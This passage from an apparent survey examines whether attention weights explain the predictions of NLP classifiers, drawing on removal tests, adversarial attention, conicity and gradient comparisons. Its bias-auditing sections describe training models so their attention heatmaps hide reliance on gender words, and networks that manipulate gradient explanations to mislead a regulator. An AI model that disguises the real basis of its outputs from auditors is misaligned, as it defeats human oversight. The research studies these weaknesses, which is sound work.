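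Removing one weight at a time could miss a group of words that matter together, so Serrano and Smith also removed weights from highest to lowest until the predicted label changed. An ideal ranking would change the label with the fewest possible removals. Finding that minimum would mean trying every subset of weights, so they compared the attention ranking with three others: a random ranking, the gradient of the predicted label's probability with respect to each attention weight, and that gradient multiplied by the weight.

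Ordering by attention often changed the label sooner than random ordering did, but ordering by gradients usually did better. In ten of the 16 models with encoders, gradients gave a smaller set than attention for more than half of the texts. In all 16, gradients gave the smaller set at least 1.6 times as often as attention did.

The gradient ordering has the advantage of using information that attention weights lack. Because the output layer is linear, the gradient for position i depends on how strongly h_i favours the predicted label over the others. Multiplying the gradient by the attention weight accounts for both the size of the weight and the direction of its effect, and this product did best on single removals. In all 24 models, removing its top-ranked item changed the label more often than removing the item with the highest attention weight. The gradient alone did worse than attention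 on that test in 14 of the 24. The size of an attention weight therefore carries information about influence, but a heatmap of the weights omits how strongly each position favours the predicted label.

Many labels also changed only after a very large number of positions were removed. For some models and orderings, at least half of the texts kept their label until all or nearly all positions were gone. An explanation that needs hundreds of words is not much use to a reader, even if correct. Labels changed much sooner in single-layer models with convolutional encoders, and sooner still in models without encoders, where attention ranked positions about as well as gradients or better. This fits the results for Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder and suggests that recurrent encoders spread the evidence for a label across many positions.

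### Does the task need attention at all?

Predictions might also be insensitive to attention weights because of the dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the BiLSTM classifiers with every attention weight fixed at the same value, 1/T for a text of T words. They argued that if these models perform as well as ordinary ones, the task doesn't need attention, so altering the weights can't test whether attention explains the predictions. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

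| Dataset | Learned attention | Uniform weights |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news datasets from their later experiments and kept SST as a borderline case. Attention helps most on the diabetes task, where positive predictions were also hardest to manipulate.

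A uniform baseline shows how well a different model could do without learned attention, but not whether the ordinary model relies on the attention it learned. To measure both, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, trained some models with uniform weights from the start and imposed uniform or shuffled weights on models that had trained normally. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, except in the last row, which uses BLEU, a translation score based on overlap with reference translations.

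| Dataset | Ordinary attention | Uniform in training and testing | Uniform in testing only | Shuffled in testing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| IMDB | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Yelp | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| SNLI | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| CNN (question answering) | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| bAbI, one supporting fact | 96.1 | −44.4 | −63.4 | −67.8 |
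| Multi30k (translation, BLEU) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

On IMDB, training a model with uniform attention weights lowers its score by 0.8 points, but making the weights uniform after training lowers it by 6.3. The trained model therefore depends on attention even though the task barely needs it. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention is not worth testing as an explanation on tasks where a uniform baseline does well. Their argument works well for AG News, where both losses are small. Elsewhere, a good uniform baseline is not a reason to skip the test, because people want to explain the model they have.

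### One text or two

The losses are far larger in the lower half of the table, where the model reads two texts or writes a translation. Vashishth and colleagues concluded that attention weights are interpretable in those tasks but not in tasks with a single text. They reasoned that when there is only one text, each position's score depends on that position's hidden state and on fixed parameters. Attention then has the form of a gating unit, a component that scales its input by a factor computed from the same input:

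h(X) = f(X) ⊙ σ(g(X))

Here f leaves the hidden states unchanged, g computes the attention scores, ⊙ is element-by-element multiplication, and a softmax replaces the usual σ. This reduction fails with two texts, because the score also depends on the second text.

The reduction is correct, but it does not explain why altering the weights would have little effect. A gate can block information completely, so changing which gates are open should change the prediction if the blocked information is relevant to it. Shuffling the weights lowered the scores of Vashishth and colleagues' own IMDB and Yelp models by 5 to 8 points.

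The collapse on paired texts has a simpler cause in the design of the models. For SNLI, the output layer receives a weighted sum of the hidden states of one sentence, the premise, while the other sentence, the hypothesis, affects only the weights. With uniform weights, the classifier therefore receives no information about the hypothesis, and accuracy falls to 33.9%, about the same as guessing among three labels. This proves that the weights carry information the model needs, but not that the most heavily weighted words are the reasons for the answer. The weights could convey the hypothesis through a pattern that no reader would recognise, and shuffling would destroy that pattern too.

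Vashishth and colleagues also asked annotators whether the three most heavily weighted words were relevant to the prediction. With the original weights, the annotators said yes for 84% of IMDB reviews and 98.5% of bAbI questions. Shuffling the weights reduced the model's accuracy from 91% to 84% on the reviews and from 98% to 24% on the questions. The annotators' answers measure plausibility. Together with the drop in accuracy, they make a reasonable case for treating attention as an explanation on bAbI, whose short artificial stories contain a known supporting fact. The case is harder to extend to SNLI, where shuffling would make accuracy collapse whichever words had the weight.

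When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights in the transformer BERT, this had a substantial effect on a single-text task too. They attribute this to self-attention, in which each word's weights depend on other words, so the gating argument no longer applies. However, they shuffled more and more layers at once, so each later layer had to process increasingly unfamiliar vectors. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) extends similar tests to small language models that generate text.

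### Do altered weights put the model in unfamiliar states?

Overwriting part of a network can show how it normally behaves only if the network could plausibly be in the altered state. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) identifies this assumption behind much of interpretability research. Serrano and Smith rescaled their weights to make the altered state more plausible, but rescaling only partly solves the problem. If adversarial weights put nearly all the attention on "was", the output layer receives almost nothing but the hidden state at "was", although in training it may only have received mixtures of hidden states dominated by words such as "waste".

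Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common ways of editing a network's internal vectors push them away from the values the network produces naturally. They stress that this does not by itself invalidate a method. Adding a shift v to a vector h is harmless to a layer with weights W if the layer's output stays the same, that is, if W(h + v) = Wh. The shift is "pernicious" if it activates pathways that the network does not normally use, since the network may then give the expected answer for the wrong reason.

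This distinction makes some of the attention results more trustworthy than others. In Jain and Wallace's classifiers, only a linear output layer and a final activation function follow the weighted sum, so there are no dormant pathways for an unfamiliar vector to activate. If changing the weights leaves the prediction unchanged, either the weighted average of the output scores hardly moved or the model was too confident for the movement to show. Unfamiliar vectors are a more serious concern when the prediction does change. The 6.3-point loss on IMDB could mean that the model relied on its attention weights or that its output layer handled unfamiliar vectors badly, and the accuracy figures cannot distinguish these explanations. In a transformer, many nonlinear layers follow each attention layer, so unfamiliar vectors could affect both kinds of result.

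Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) argue in *Why Attention is Not Explanation* that attention layers over text cannot provide causal explanations, and they recommend looking for non-causal ones. They use an account of causation from the philosophy of science in which a causal claim requires a "surgical" intervention, one that changes the supposed cause without disturbing anything else that affects the outcome. Their conclusion seems too strong for claims about the weights themselves, because a researcher can change those while holding every hidden state fixed. It is more convincing for claims about words, because changing the weight on one hidden state also changes the contribution of every other word mixed into it.

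A recent definition makes the validity of the intervention part of faithfulness itself. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define an attribution as faithful with respect to a particular model, a family of interventions and a tolerance ξ, and require two things:

- Agreement: the attribution's scores predict the effect of each intervention to within ξ.
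- Validity: the model was trained on the altered states that the interventions produce, or training explicitly prepared it for them.

Their own language model, Steerling-8B, learns by filling in masked words, so masking a word to measure its importance is a valid intervention. Jain and Wallace's classifiers were not trained on shuffled or adversarial attention weights, so those interventions fail the validity condition. This weakens the tests as evidence against attention as an explanation, but it does not make the heatmaps faithful. The definition requires an attribution to satisfy both conditions, and ordinary training does not prepare a model for any particular change to its attention weights.

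An obvious remedy is to train the model on the altered states. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) does this for tests that remove words. It adds to each training batch a copy of every text with most of its words removed at random and its label unchanged, and the resulting models handle such texts much better. The same approach is less useful for attention. A model trained on texts with missing words still has to use the words that remain, whereas a model trained with random attention weights can learn to manage without informative weights. When Vashishth and colleagues trained an IMDB model with random weights throughout, it lost only 0.6 points, compared with 6.4 for an ordinary model that received random weights after training. Because the first model had learned to do without informative weights, its robustness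 is not evidence about the ordinary model, whose heatmap people want to interpret.

Madsen and colleagues also accept changes to a model's internal variables if the new values stay within the range observed in normal use. For attention, the closest equivalent would be to test only weights that a trained attention component produces from the text. This would rule out most of the adversarial weights found separately for each text.

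## Can a model be trained to attend elsewhere and still predict the same?

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that no trained model had produced Jain and Wallace's altered attention weights. They then tried to train models that would produce such weights, and largely succeeded.

Retraining is a stricter test than searching for new attention weights for each text separately. A trained model has to compute the weights for every text from one set of parameters, including texts outside its training data. For an IMDB review with the words "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", the per-text search moved all the attention to one arbitrary word, while the trained model still gave weights above 0.1 to several words. Both kept the predicted probability of "positive" above 0.998.

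### The trained adversary

The method starts from an ordinary BiLSTM classifier, the base model b. A second model of the same design, the adversary a, then trains on this loss for each text:

L = TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

The first term penalises predictions that differ from the base model's, and the second rewards attention weights that differ from the base model's. The loss does not use the correct labels, so the adversary learns its predictions only from the base model.

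The parameter λ sets how large a change in the predictions a given change in attention can offset in the loss. Suppose the base model gives the words in "dull little film" weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the adversary gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The KL term is then 1.46. With λ at 0.0008, this lowers the loss by about 0.0012, enough to offset a change of 0.12 percentage points in the predicted probability.

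For each dataset, the table gives the adversary with the highest F1 among those whose attention differed from the base model's by an average JSD of more than 0.4.

| Dataset | F1, base model | F1, adversary | TVD | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

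These TVDs overstate the effect of moving attention, because they partly reflect imperfect imitation. With λ at zero, the IMDB adversary already had a TVD of 0.011, with a JSD of 0.043. Raising the JSD to 0.405 added only 0.003 to the TVD. At a λ of 0.001, the JSD reached 0.615, close to its maximum, and F1 was still 0.905.

Wiegreffe and Pinter plotted TVD against JSD as λ varied. A convex curve, flat at first and steep later, means that attention can move a long way before the predictions change much, which supports the claim that attention is not explanation. A concave curve means that even a small move in attention changes the predictions substantially. Most of the curves were convex, and Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that this supports the claim that attention scores are easy to manipulate. On SST, attention could move almost without limit with no real harm to the predictions. Attention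 was hardest to manipulate on the diabetes task, where F1 had fallen to 0.690 when JSD reached 0.646, and the curve for diabetic patients alone was nearly concave. They also found that Jain and Wallace's per-text search had considerably exaggerated how easily attention can change.

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) independently reproduced this result on seven classification datasets in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*. On IMDB, their adversarial model's attention differed from the original model's by a JSD of 0.482, while its predictions differed by a TVD of 0.021. However, the method failed to produce different attention on question answering and natural language inference. This fits the design of these models, in which the question or hypothesis affects the output only through the attention weights.

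### Do the adversary's weights help another model?

Wiegreffe and Pinter doubted that the adversaries' heatmaps were as good as the originals and devised a diagnostic to compare them. They replaced the BiLSTM with Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder, which uses no context. They trained this model on the correct labels while fixing its attention weights for each text to values from outside the model. If the weights mark words that matter for the task, they should help a model that can use only the individual words.

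The table gives the simpler model's F1 with four sources of weights. The adversaries here all used a λ of 0.001.

| Source of weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Base BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The base model's weights helped the simpler model more than weights it learned itself. On SST and IMDB, the adversary's weights did worse than uniform ones. A classifier that always predicted "positive" would score about 0.67 on both datasets, so the adversary's weights gave the simpler model almost no useful information.

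This is good evidence that ordinary attention weights are not arbitrary. They tend to fall on words related to the label, and another model can use this. But their usefulness to a second model doesn't establish that they are faithful, because faithfulness concerns what the first model relied on. A person's highlighting of the emotional words in a review would probably guide the second model well too, whatever the BiLSTM had used.

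The weights can also help the simpler model without marking important words, because the BiLSTM computes them from the whole text and they can therefore carry information about the label. For example, a BiLSTM might attend to a comma in every positive review and a full stop in every negative one. The simpler model could learn to predict the label from the punctuation and would score as well as the BiLSTM, but the heatmap would not explain why a review was classified as positive or negative.

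An adversary's weights can fail the diagnostic and still be faithful to the adversary. On IMDB, the adversary's weights reduced the simpler model's score to 0.700, but the adversary itself scored 0.905 because its attention applies to hidden states that contain information from other words. Wen and colleagues estimated how much information each hidden state carries about the model's output and compared this with how much attention it receives. The two rankings mostly agreed in ordinary BiLSTMs with additive attention, and the correlation was only 0.02 to 0.09 lower in the adversaries. An adversary can therefore attend most to the hidden states that are informative about its output, even when a heatmap of its weights highlights the wrong words.

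Anemia is the exception, where the adversary's weights helped as much as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that a few telling words in these hospital summaries are hard to replace, and note that this adversary's attention differed less from the base model's (a JSD of about 0.58, against more than 0.61 elsewhere). That gap seems too small to explain much. If two such different heatmaps both pass, passing does not show which one is faithful. Wen and colleagues fairly conclude that the overall result weakens the claim that attention is not explanation, without suggesting that it is.

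### What a successful adversary proves

As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, the trained adversary counts against faithfulness only if models that make the same predictions must reach them in the same way. This assumption is especially doubtful here because the adversary has its own encoder, trained under a different loss. The adversary does prove that accurate predictions on these tasks do not determine where a model attends, so nobody can infer from a model's accuracy that its heatmap shows the reasons for its predictions.

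Transformers trained without any adversarial term can also learn different attention patterns while making similar predictions. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of balanced brackets such as "[()]". The obvious way to predict the next closing bracket is to look back to the last unmatched opening one. Models with at least 97% accuracy typically had attention patterns that did not match this method and differed greatly between models. The paper also proves that a transformer can solve the task with uniform attention in the second layer, given suitable parameters elsewhere.

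Tutek and Šnajder (2020) reran the adversary experiment in *Staying True to Your Word* but drew few conclusions from it, for two reasons. The first is that an adversary trained to match the base model's outputs must also copy its mistakes, which probably pushes it to use the same patterns in the data and so to attend similarly. This is a fair point, but it makes the successful adversaries more impressive, since they attended elsewhere despite the restriction. It matters more where the search for an adversary failed, because a model trained on the true labels might have had more freedom to attend elsewhere.

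Their second and more damaging objection is that a high JSD doesn't show whether the new attention is an equally sensible alternative or a misleading one. Moving all the weight from "superb" to "wonderful" would give the maximum JSD, even though either word is a good reason for the answer. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to know which words the model's answer depends on.

### Hiding the words that matter

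Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, avoided this problem by choosing the words in advance. They picked tasks in which certain words were known to improve accuracy, called these words impermissible, and trained models to give them as little attention as possible. To the ordinary task loss they added

R = −λ log(1 − αᵀm)

where m is 1 for an impermissible word and 0 for any other, so that αᵀm is the total attention on impermissible words. If that total is 0.9, the penalty is 2.3λ, and if it is 0.01, the penalty is only 0.01λ. The penalty doesn't specify where else the attention should go.

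They used four classification tasks:

- Occupation: tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. Most of the surgeons were men, and the researchers removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians to strengthen the link. The impermissible words are gender indicators such as "she" and "Mr."
- Gender: label Wikipedia biographies as male or female, where the pronouns alone determined the label.
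- Sentiment: judge a film review followed by an unrelated Wikipedia sentence. The whole review is impermissible.
- Admission: predict from a reference letter whether a student got into graduate school. The student's rank and percentile are impermissible.

The table shows accuracy and the attention on impermissible words, both in percent, with λ = 1. For BERT, the attention figure is from the head that puts the most attention on these words.

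| Model and task | Accuracy without the words | Accuracy, ordinary | Attention, ordinary | Accuracy, penalised | Attention, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, occupation | 93.3 | 96.4 | 50.3 | 96.7 | < 0.01 |
| BiLSTM, gender | 63.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | < 0.000001 |
| BiLSTM, sentiment | 49.1 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 61.0 | 0.07 |
| BiLSTM, admission | 74.7 | 77.5 | 4.9 | 74.2 | < 0.01 |
| BERT, occupation | 95.0 | 97.2 | 99.7 | 97.4 | < 0.001 |
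| BERT, gender | 72.8 | 100 | 99.7 | 99.8 | < 0.0001 |
| BERT, sentiment | 50.4 | 90.8 | 96.2 | 90.2 | < 0.001 |
| BERT, admission | 68.2 | 74.7 | 28.9 | 75.9 | < 0.01 |

The gender task is the clearest case, because the penalised BiLSTM gave the pronouns practically no attention and still labelled every biography correctly, which it could not have done without using them. BERT kept its accuracy on all four tasks, but the BiLSTM lost 16 points on sentiment. On admission, the BiLSTM did no better than a model trained without the rank and percentile, so the penalty may have stopped it from using them.

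The method also worked when the model produced a sequence instead of a label. In a task that involved reversing a list of words, each output word has one known source. The penalty cut attention on that source from 94.1% to 0.01%, while accuracy fell only from 100% to 99.8%. In English-to-German translation, attention on the matching source words fell from 20.6% to 7.0% and the BLEU score from 24.4 to 23.7. Vashishth and colleagues had considered attention interpretable in translation, but these results suggest that this depends on how the model was trained.

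Pruthi and colleagues found two ways the classifiers kept using the hidden words. In the BiLSTM, the encoder had copied the information into neighbouring hidden states. When they set the attention on the pronouns to exactly zero, the model still labelled over 99% of the biographies correctly. A simpler model, with attention directly over word embeddings, could not copy information this way, and its accuracy fell to about 50% after the same change. It had instead learned much longer vectors for the pronouns. A vector 100 times as long with a weight 100 times as small contributes the same amount to the weighted sum.

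They then tested whether the heatmaps would fool people. Three graduate students looked at 50 occupation predictions from each of three BiLSTMs, all about 96% accurate and reliant on gender. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions from the model with ordinary attention. The figure was 0% for both the penalised model and an adversary trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method.

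Of the two manipulated models, the students trusted the penalised one more. They rated, from 1 to 4, how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions, giving ordinary attention 3.00, the penalised model 2.67 and the adversary 1.00. The adversary usually put all its attention on one uninformative word, which looked wrong. The penalised model still highlighted words such as "medicine", so its heatmap looked sensible. Three people is a very small sample, though they agreed almost perfectly.

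### Auditing a model for bias

This matters because people have used attention to look for bias. Pruthi and colleagues cite an earlier study that checked occupation classifiers for gender bias by measuring attention to words such as "she", and they warn that a developer could use their penalty to mislead a regulator. Low attention to gender words therefore cannot show that a model is unbiased, especially when the developer supplies both the model and the heatmap. High attention to them is still a reason to investigate, and it would have been a correct warning in their ordinary BiLSTM.

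The same problem can arise without any intent to deceive. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) trained hate-speech classifiers with a penalty on the importance of words that name a race, gender or religion. They chose the strength of the penalty based on both fairness and accuracy. Penalising attention reduced several measures of bias in BERT, but some biased predictions remained, and attention had become much worse at identifying them, especially in models trained with an attention penalty. Scores based on removing words or on the size of gradients were less affected.

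An auditor who uses gradients instead of attention can still be deliberately deceived. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) merged a trained classifier with a second network that dominates the gradients without affecting the predictions. This second network could make the heatmaps highlight only function words.

A safer test is to change the text and see whether the prediction changes, for instance by replacing "she" with "he" throughout a biography. The hate-speech study used such swaps on 200 to 500 texts to rank models by fairness, and none of the 16 explanation methods it tried consistently matched this test. Neither the attention penalty nor the gradient trick can hide a change in the output. However, the swap covers only the words that the auditor thinks to replace, so a biography that still mentions a women's college would reveal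 the person's gender.

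## Why can a word get high attention and have little influence?

After ordinary training, a word with high attention often hardly affects the prediction. Pruthi and colleagues produced the reverse by training models to use words that got almost no attention. In a BiLSTM classifier, position t adds α_t(θ·h_t) to the output score, so its contribution depends on the hidden state h_t as well as the attention weight α_t. That hidden state may contain little information about the word at t, may closely resemble every other hidden state, or may point in a direction the output layer ignores. In a transformer, a head can also produce the same output from many different sets of attention weights, and many heads put much of their attention on a token with almost no content.

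### The hidden state is not the word

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how much of each word remains in the hidden states of BERT. They took the gradient of a hidden state e_j with respect to each input embedding x_i, and divided its length by the total for all the words:

c_ij = ‖∂e_j/∂x_i‖ / Σ_k ‖∂e_j/∂x_k‖

The result, c_ij, is word i's share in the hidden state at position j. Across 408 short texts, a word's median share in the hidden state at its own position was 30.6% after the first of BERT's 12 layers, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other word had the largest share at 30% of positions.

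The position's own word still stands out against an even share, which would be about 1.7% in a text of average length (58 tokens). Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map that identified the correct input word from 93% of last-layer hidden states. This is possible because a vector can identify a word even when most of its content comes from other words. When a heatmap of a late layer shades a word, much of the weight therefore applies to the word's context.

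BiLSTMs can lose even more information about the word. Tutek and Šnajder estimated the mutual information between embeddings and hidden states, which measures how much knowing one narrows down the other. For frequent words, ordinary classifiers scored 2.32 on SST and 1.57 on 20 Newsgroups, while models that add each word's embedding directly to its hidden state scored 5.06 and 4.35. Tutek and Šnajder note that nothing in classification training makes a model keep word information that does not help predict the label.

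Attention often falls on punctuation. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, found that a one-directional LSTM gave punctuation marks 28.6% of its attention on Yelp reviews and 34.0% on Amazon reviews, though they made up only about 11% of the tokens in each. They suspect that the hidden states at these positions summarise the surrounding text. If so, the attention weight on a full stop may strongly affect the prediction even though the full stop itself has little effect.

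### Hidden states that are nearly alike

A large weight also has little effect if the hidden states at all positions are nearly the same. For an example where they differ and the weights do affect the output, suppose three words have attention weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and their hidden states have output scores θ·h_t of 0, 0 and −5. The weighted sum is −4, which gives a probability of 0.018 for "positive". Swapping the first and last weights changes the sum to −0.5 and the probability to 0.378.

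If all three positions instead have an output score of −4, the weighted sum is again −4 and the probability 0.018. Both would stay the same if the weights were swapped or replaced with any others that sum to 1. The two models have the same heatmap and the same prediction, but the large weight on the third word affects the prediction only in the first model.

Mohankumar and colleagues argue that LSTM classifiers resemble the second case. They measure the similarity of a text's m hidden states by conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and their mean:

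conicity = (1/m) Σ_i cos(h_i, h̄), where h̄ = (1/m) Σ_j h_j

Conicity is 1 if all the vectors point the same way. In the trained LSTMs it ranged from 0.43 to 0.77, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors pointing in random directions. Random vectors score above zero because each vector is compared with a mean that includes it. For m unrelated vectors of equal length, conicity is about 1/√m, or 0.24 for a 17-word sentence, the average length in SST.

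High conicity means that the hidden states lie in a cone around their mean. Their weighted sum must lie in the same cone, so very different attention weights can produce similar sums. However, a cosine of 0.77 corresponds to an angle of about 40 degrees, so the hidden states can still differ a fair amount.

Conicity also doesn't account for which differences between vectors the output layer uses. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a conicity of 0.995, but an output layer with θ = (0, 4) gives them scores of 4 and −4, so the attention weights alone would decide the label. On SNLI and the simplest bAbI task, conicity was 0.56, well above the random figures, but accuracy fell sharply on both when Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights.

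Tutek and Šnajder used a more direct measure. They passed each hidden state through the output layer by itself, which gives the prediction the model would make if that position had all the attention. The table compares the mean probability from this test with conicity. The last column gives the fall in F1, in percentage points, when Tutek and Šnajder shuffled the attention weights in their own models.

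| Dataset | Conicity, trained LSTM | Conicity, random vectors | Mean probability from a single position | Fall in F1 after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 5.0 |
| IMDB | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 13.4 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 14.1 |
| Anemia | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 22.4 |

On AG News, which Mohankumar and colleagues did not test, the mean probability was 0.89 and the fall was only 3.9 points. Almost any position in these news articles would have produced the right label confidently, so it hardly mattered which ones had the weight. Anemia is at the other extreme on every measure. 20 Newsgroups is an exception to the pattern: its hidden states are the most alike, but shuffling caused a larger fall than on SST or IMDB. This might be because a high average can hide a few positions with very different scores. The conicity figures also come from separately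 trained models, so the comparison is only rough.

When Mohankumar and colleagues trained LSTMs to have more varied hidden states, shuffling the attention weights changed the predictions much more than it did in ordinary LSTMs. Because the experiment changed how similar the hidden states were, it is better evidence that their similarity is one reason a word can get high attention and have little influence.

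### The length of the vector

A transformer head's output at position i is also a weighted sum of vectors. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write it as

y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j), where f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)W^O

Position j contributes α_ij f(x_j) to a head's output at position i, where α_ij is the attention weight, x_j is the head's input at position j, and f turns that input into a value vector and applies the head's output matrix. The size of the contribution is the length of α_ij f(x_j), so it depends on both the weight and the length of f(x_j). A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.5 contributes a vector of length 0.4, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 6 contributes one of length 0.6. Pruthi and colleagues' simplest model learned very long vectors for pronouns, so it could rely on them while giving them little attention.

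BERT gives very large attention weights to its separator token, a marker that follows each passage of text. Earlier researchers were puzzled that changing these weights barely affected BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 extracts from Wikipedia and found that the separator's large weights usually multiplied short vectors. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators and −0.25 for commas and full stops. The separator therefore contributed little, which supports the idea that a head attends to the separator when there is no relevant information to collect from other tokens.

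For all other words, the correlation was only −0.06. Their vector lengths still varied by an average of 22% around the mean within a head, so weights alone are misleading for ordinary words too, though less than for separators. Common words tended to have shorter vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75 between length and rarity), but their attention weights had almost no relation to how common they were (0.06). The shorter vectors reduce the influence of words such as "the" in BERT, which a heatmap of weights does not show.

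In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya increased the attention on function words in small language models by 16% to 24%, which mostly did not affect the models' behaviour. This is consistent with function words having short vectors, but the absolute increase was tiny. In one model, the mean weight on a function word five tokens back rose from 0.011 to 0.014.

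Kobayashi and colleagues also tested their measure on translation, where people can identify the source word that matches each translated word. They trained a German-to-English transformer with five random seeds and matched each English word to the German word with the largest weight or the largest contribution. In the best layer, the alignment error rate was 29.8% using weights and 25.0% using contributions, compared with 28.4% for fast_align, a standard alignment program. Averaged over all layers, the error rates were 68.5% using weights and 60.4% using contributions, so the choice of layer mattered much more than the correction for length.

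### For or against the prediction

The length of a contribution does not indicate which way it pushes the prediction. In the BiLSTM classifier, θ·h_t can be positive or negative, while α_t is always positive, so a heatmap of attention weights cannot distinguish evidence for the predicted label from evidence against it.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, give the example of a Yelp review that contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The model classified it as negative, but the attention weights marked both phrases as reasons for that answer. To measure how often this happens, they removed the word with the largest explanation score from each text. If the score is positive, removing the word should make the predicted label less probable, so they counted a violation when the label became more probable.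 They averaged the results over three ways of removing a word: deleting it, setting its attention weight to zero, and replacing it with a mask token.

The table gives the proportion of violations for attention weights and for three scores that multiply each weight by all or part of the output's gradient with respect to that weight. VQA 2.0 consists of questions about images, so the test removes parts of the image.

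| Explanation score | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Weight × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Weight × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

In roughly a third of cases, removing the most heavily attended item made the model more confident in its answer. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the missing sign, since an attention weight can't be negative. But the measure in the third row, the weight multiplied by the size of its gradient, can't be negative either, yet it produced at most about as many violations as the version with the sign. The test counts every increase in confidence, however small, and removing an irrelevant word is likely to move the confidence slightly up or down. Some of the violations therefore probably come from words that hardly mattered rather than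 words that counted against the label. In both cases, a reader who takes the top word as the reason for the prediction is wrong.

Standard erasure scores largely failed to detect the problem. In two of the image models, attention weights had a violation rate of about 40% but still scored well on sufficiency. Liu and colleagues suggest that these scores depend on many words, so an error about the top word has little effect on them. They also found that almost every explanation method had more violations as they added layers to the classifiers.

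### What gradients and word removal add

In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) mathematically compared attention with other explanations for a transformer with one attention layer, several heads and a linear output. In this model, attention acts directly on the word embeddings, so disagreements between the methods cannot come from earlier layers mixing the words.

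In this model, the output of one head is f = Σ_t α_t s_t, where s_t is the score that the output layer gives to word t's value vector. The prediction is the average of f over the heads. The weights come from a query q, which belongs to a special classification token. Differentiating f with respect to the embedding e_t of any other word gives

∂f/∂e_t = α_t [W_vᵀW_ℓᵀ + (s_t − f) W_kᵀq/√d]

where W_v and W_k produce the values and keys, W_ℓ is the output layer and d is the dimension of the keys. The first term in the brackets is there because changing a word changes its value vector. The second is there because it also changes the word's attention weight, which matters only if the word's score s_t differs from the head's current output f.

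As with Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder, the attention weight multiplies the whole gradient, so a word with almost no weight has almost no gradient in that head. A large weight doesn't guarantee a large gradient, because the terms in the brackets can be small or cancel out. The effect of removing a word also depends on s_t, which a heatmap doesn't show. Averaging the attention over heads loses more information, since the same word can have a positive score in one head and a negative score in another.

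Lopardo and colleagues derived exact expressions for gradient explanations and for LIME, and concluded that both capture more useful information than attention weights. In one sentiment analysis example, every method gave "questionable" a high score. But "popular" had the highest attention score, whether they took the average or the maximum over heads, and no other method ranked it first. Only LIME and the gradient multiplied by the input showed any words counting against the prediction.

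Lopardo and colleagues show that LIME and gradient-based explanations respond to the value vectors as well as the attention weights. They acknowledge that both methods have known faults, so their analysis is weaker support for relying on either one.

### Different weights, identical output

In the earlier "dull little film" example, the words had output scores of −4, −3 and −5, so weights of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0, 0.5, 0.5) gave the same prediction. Brunner and colleagues proved that different weights can also produce the same output in any attention head if the text is long enough.

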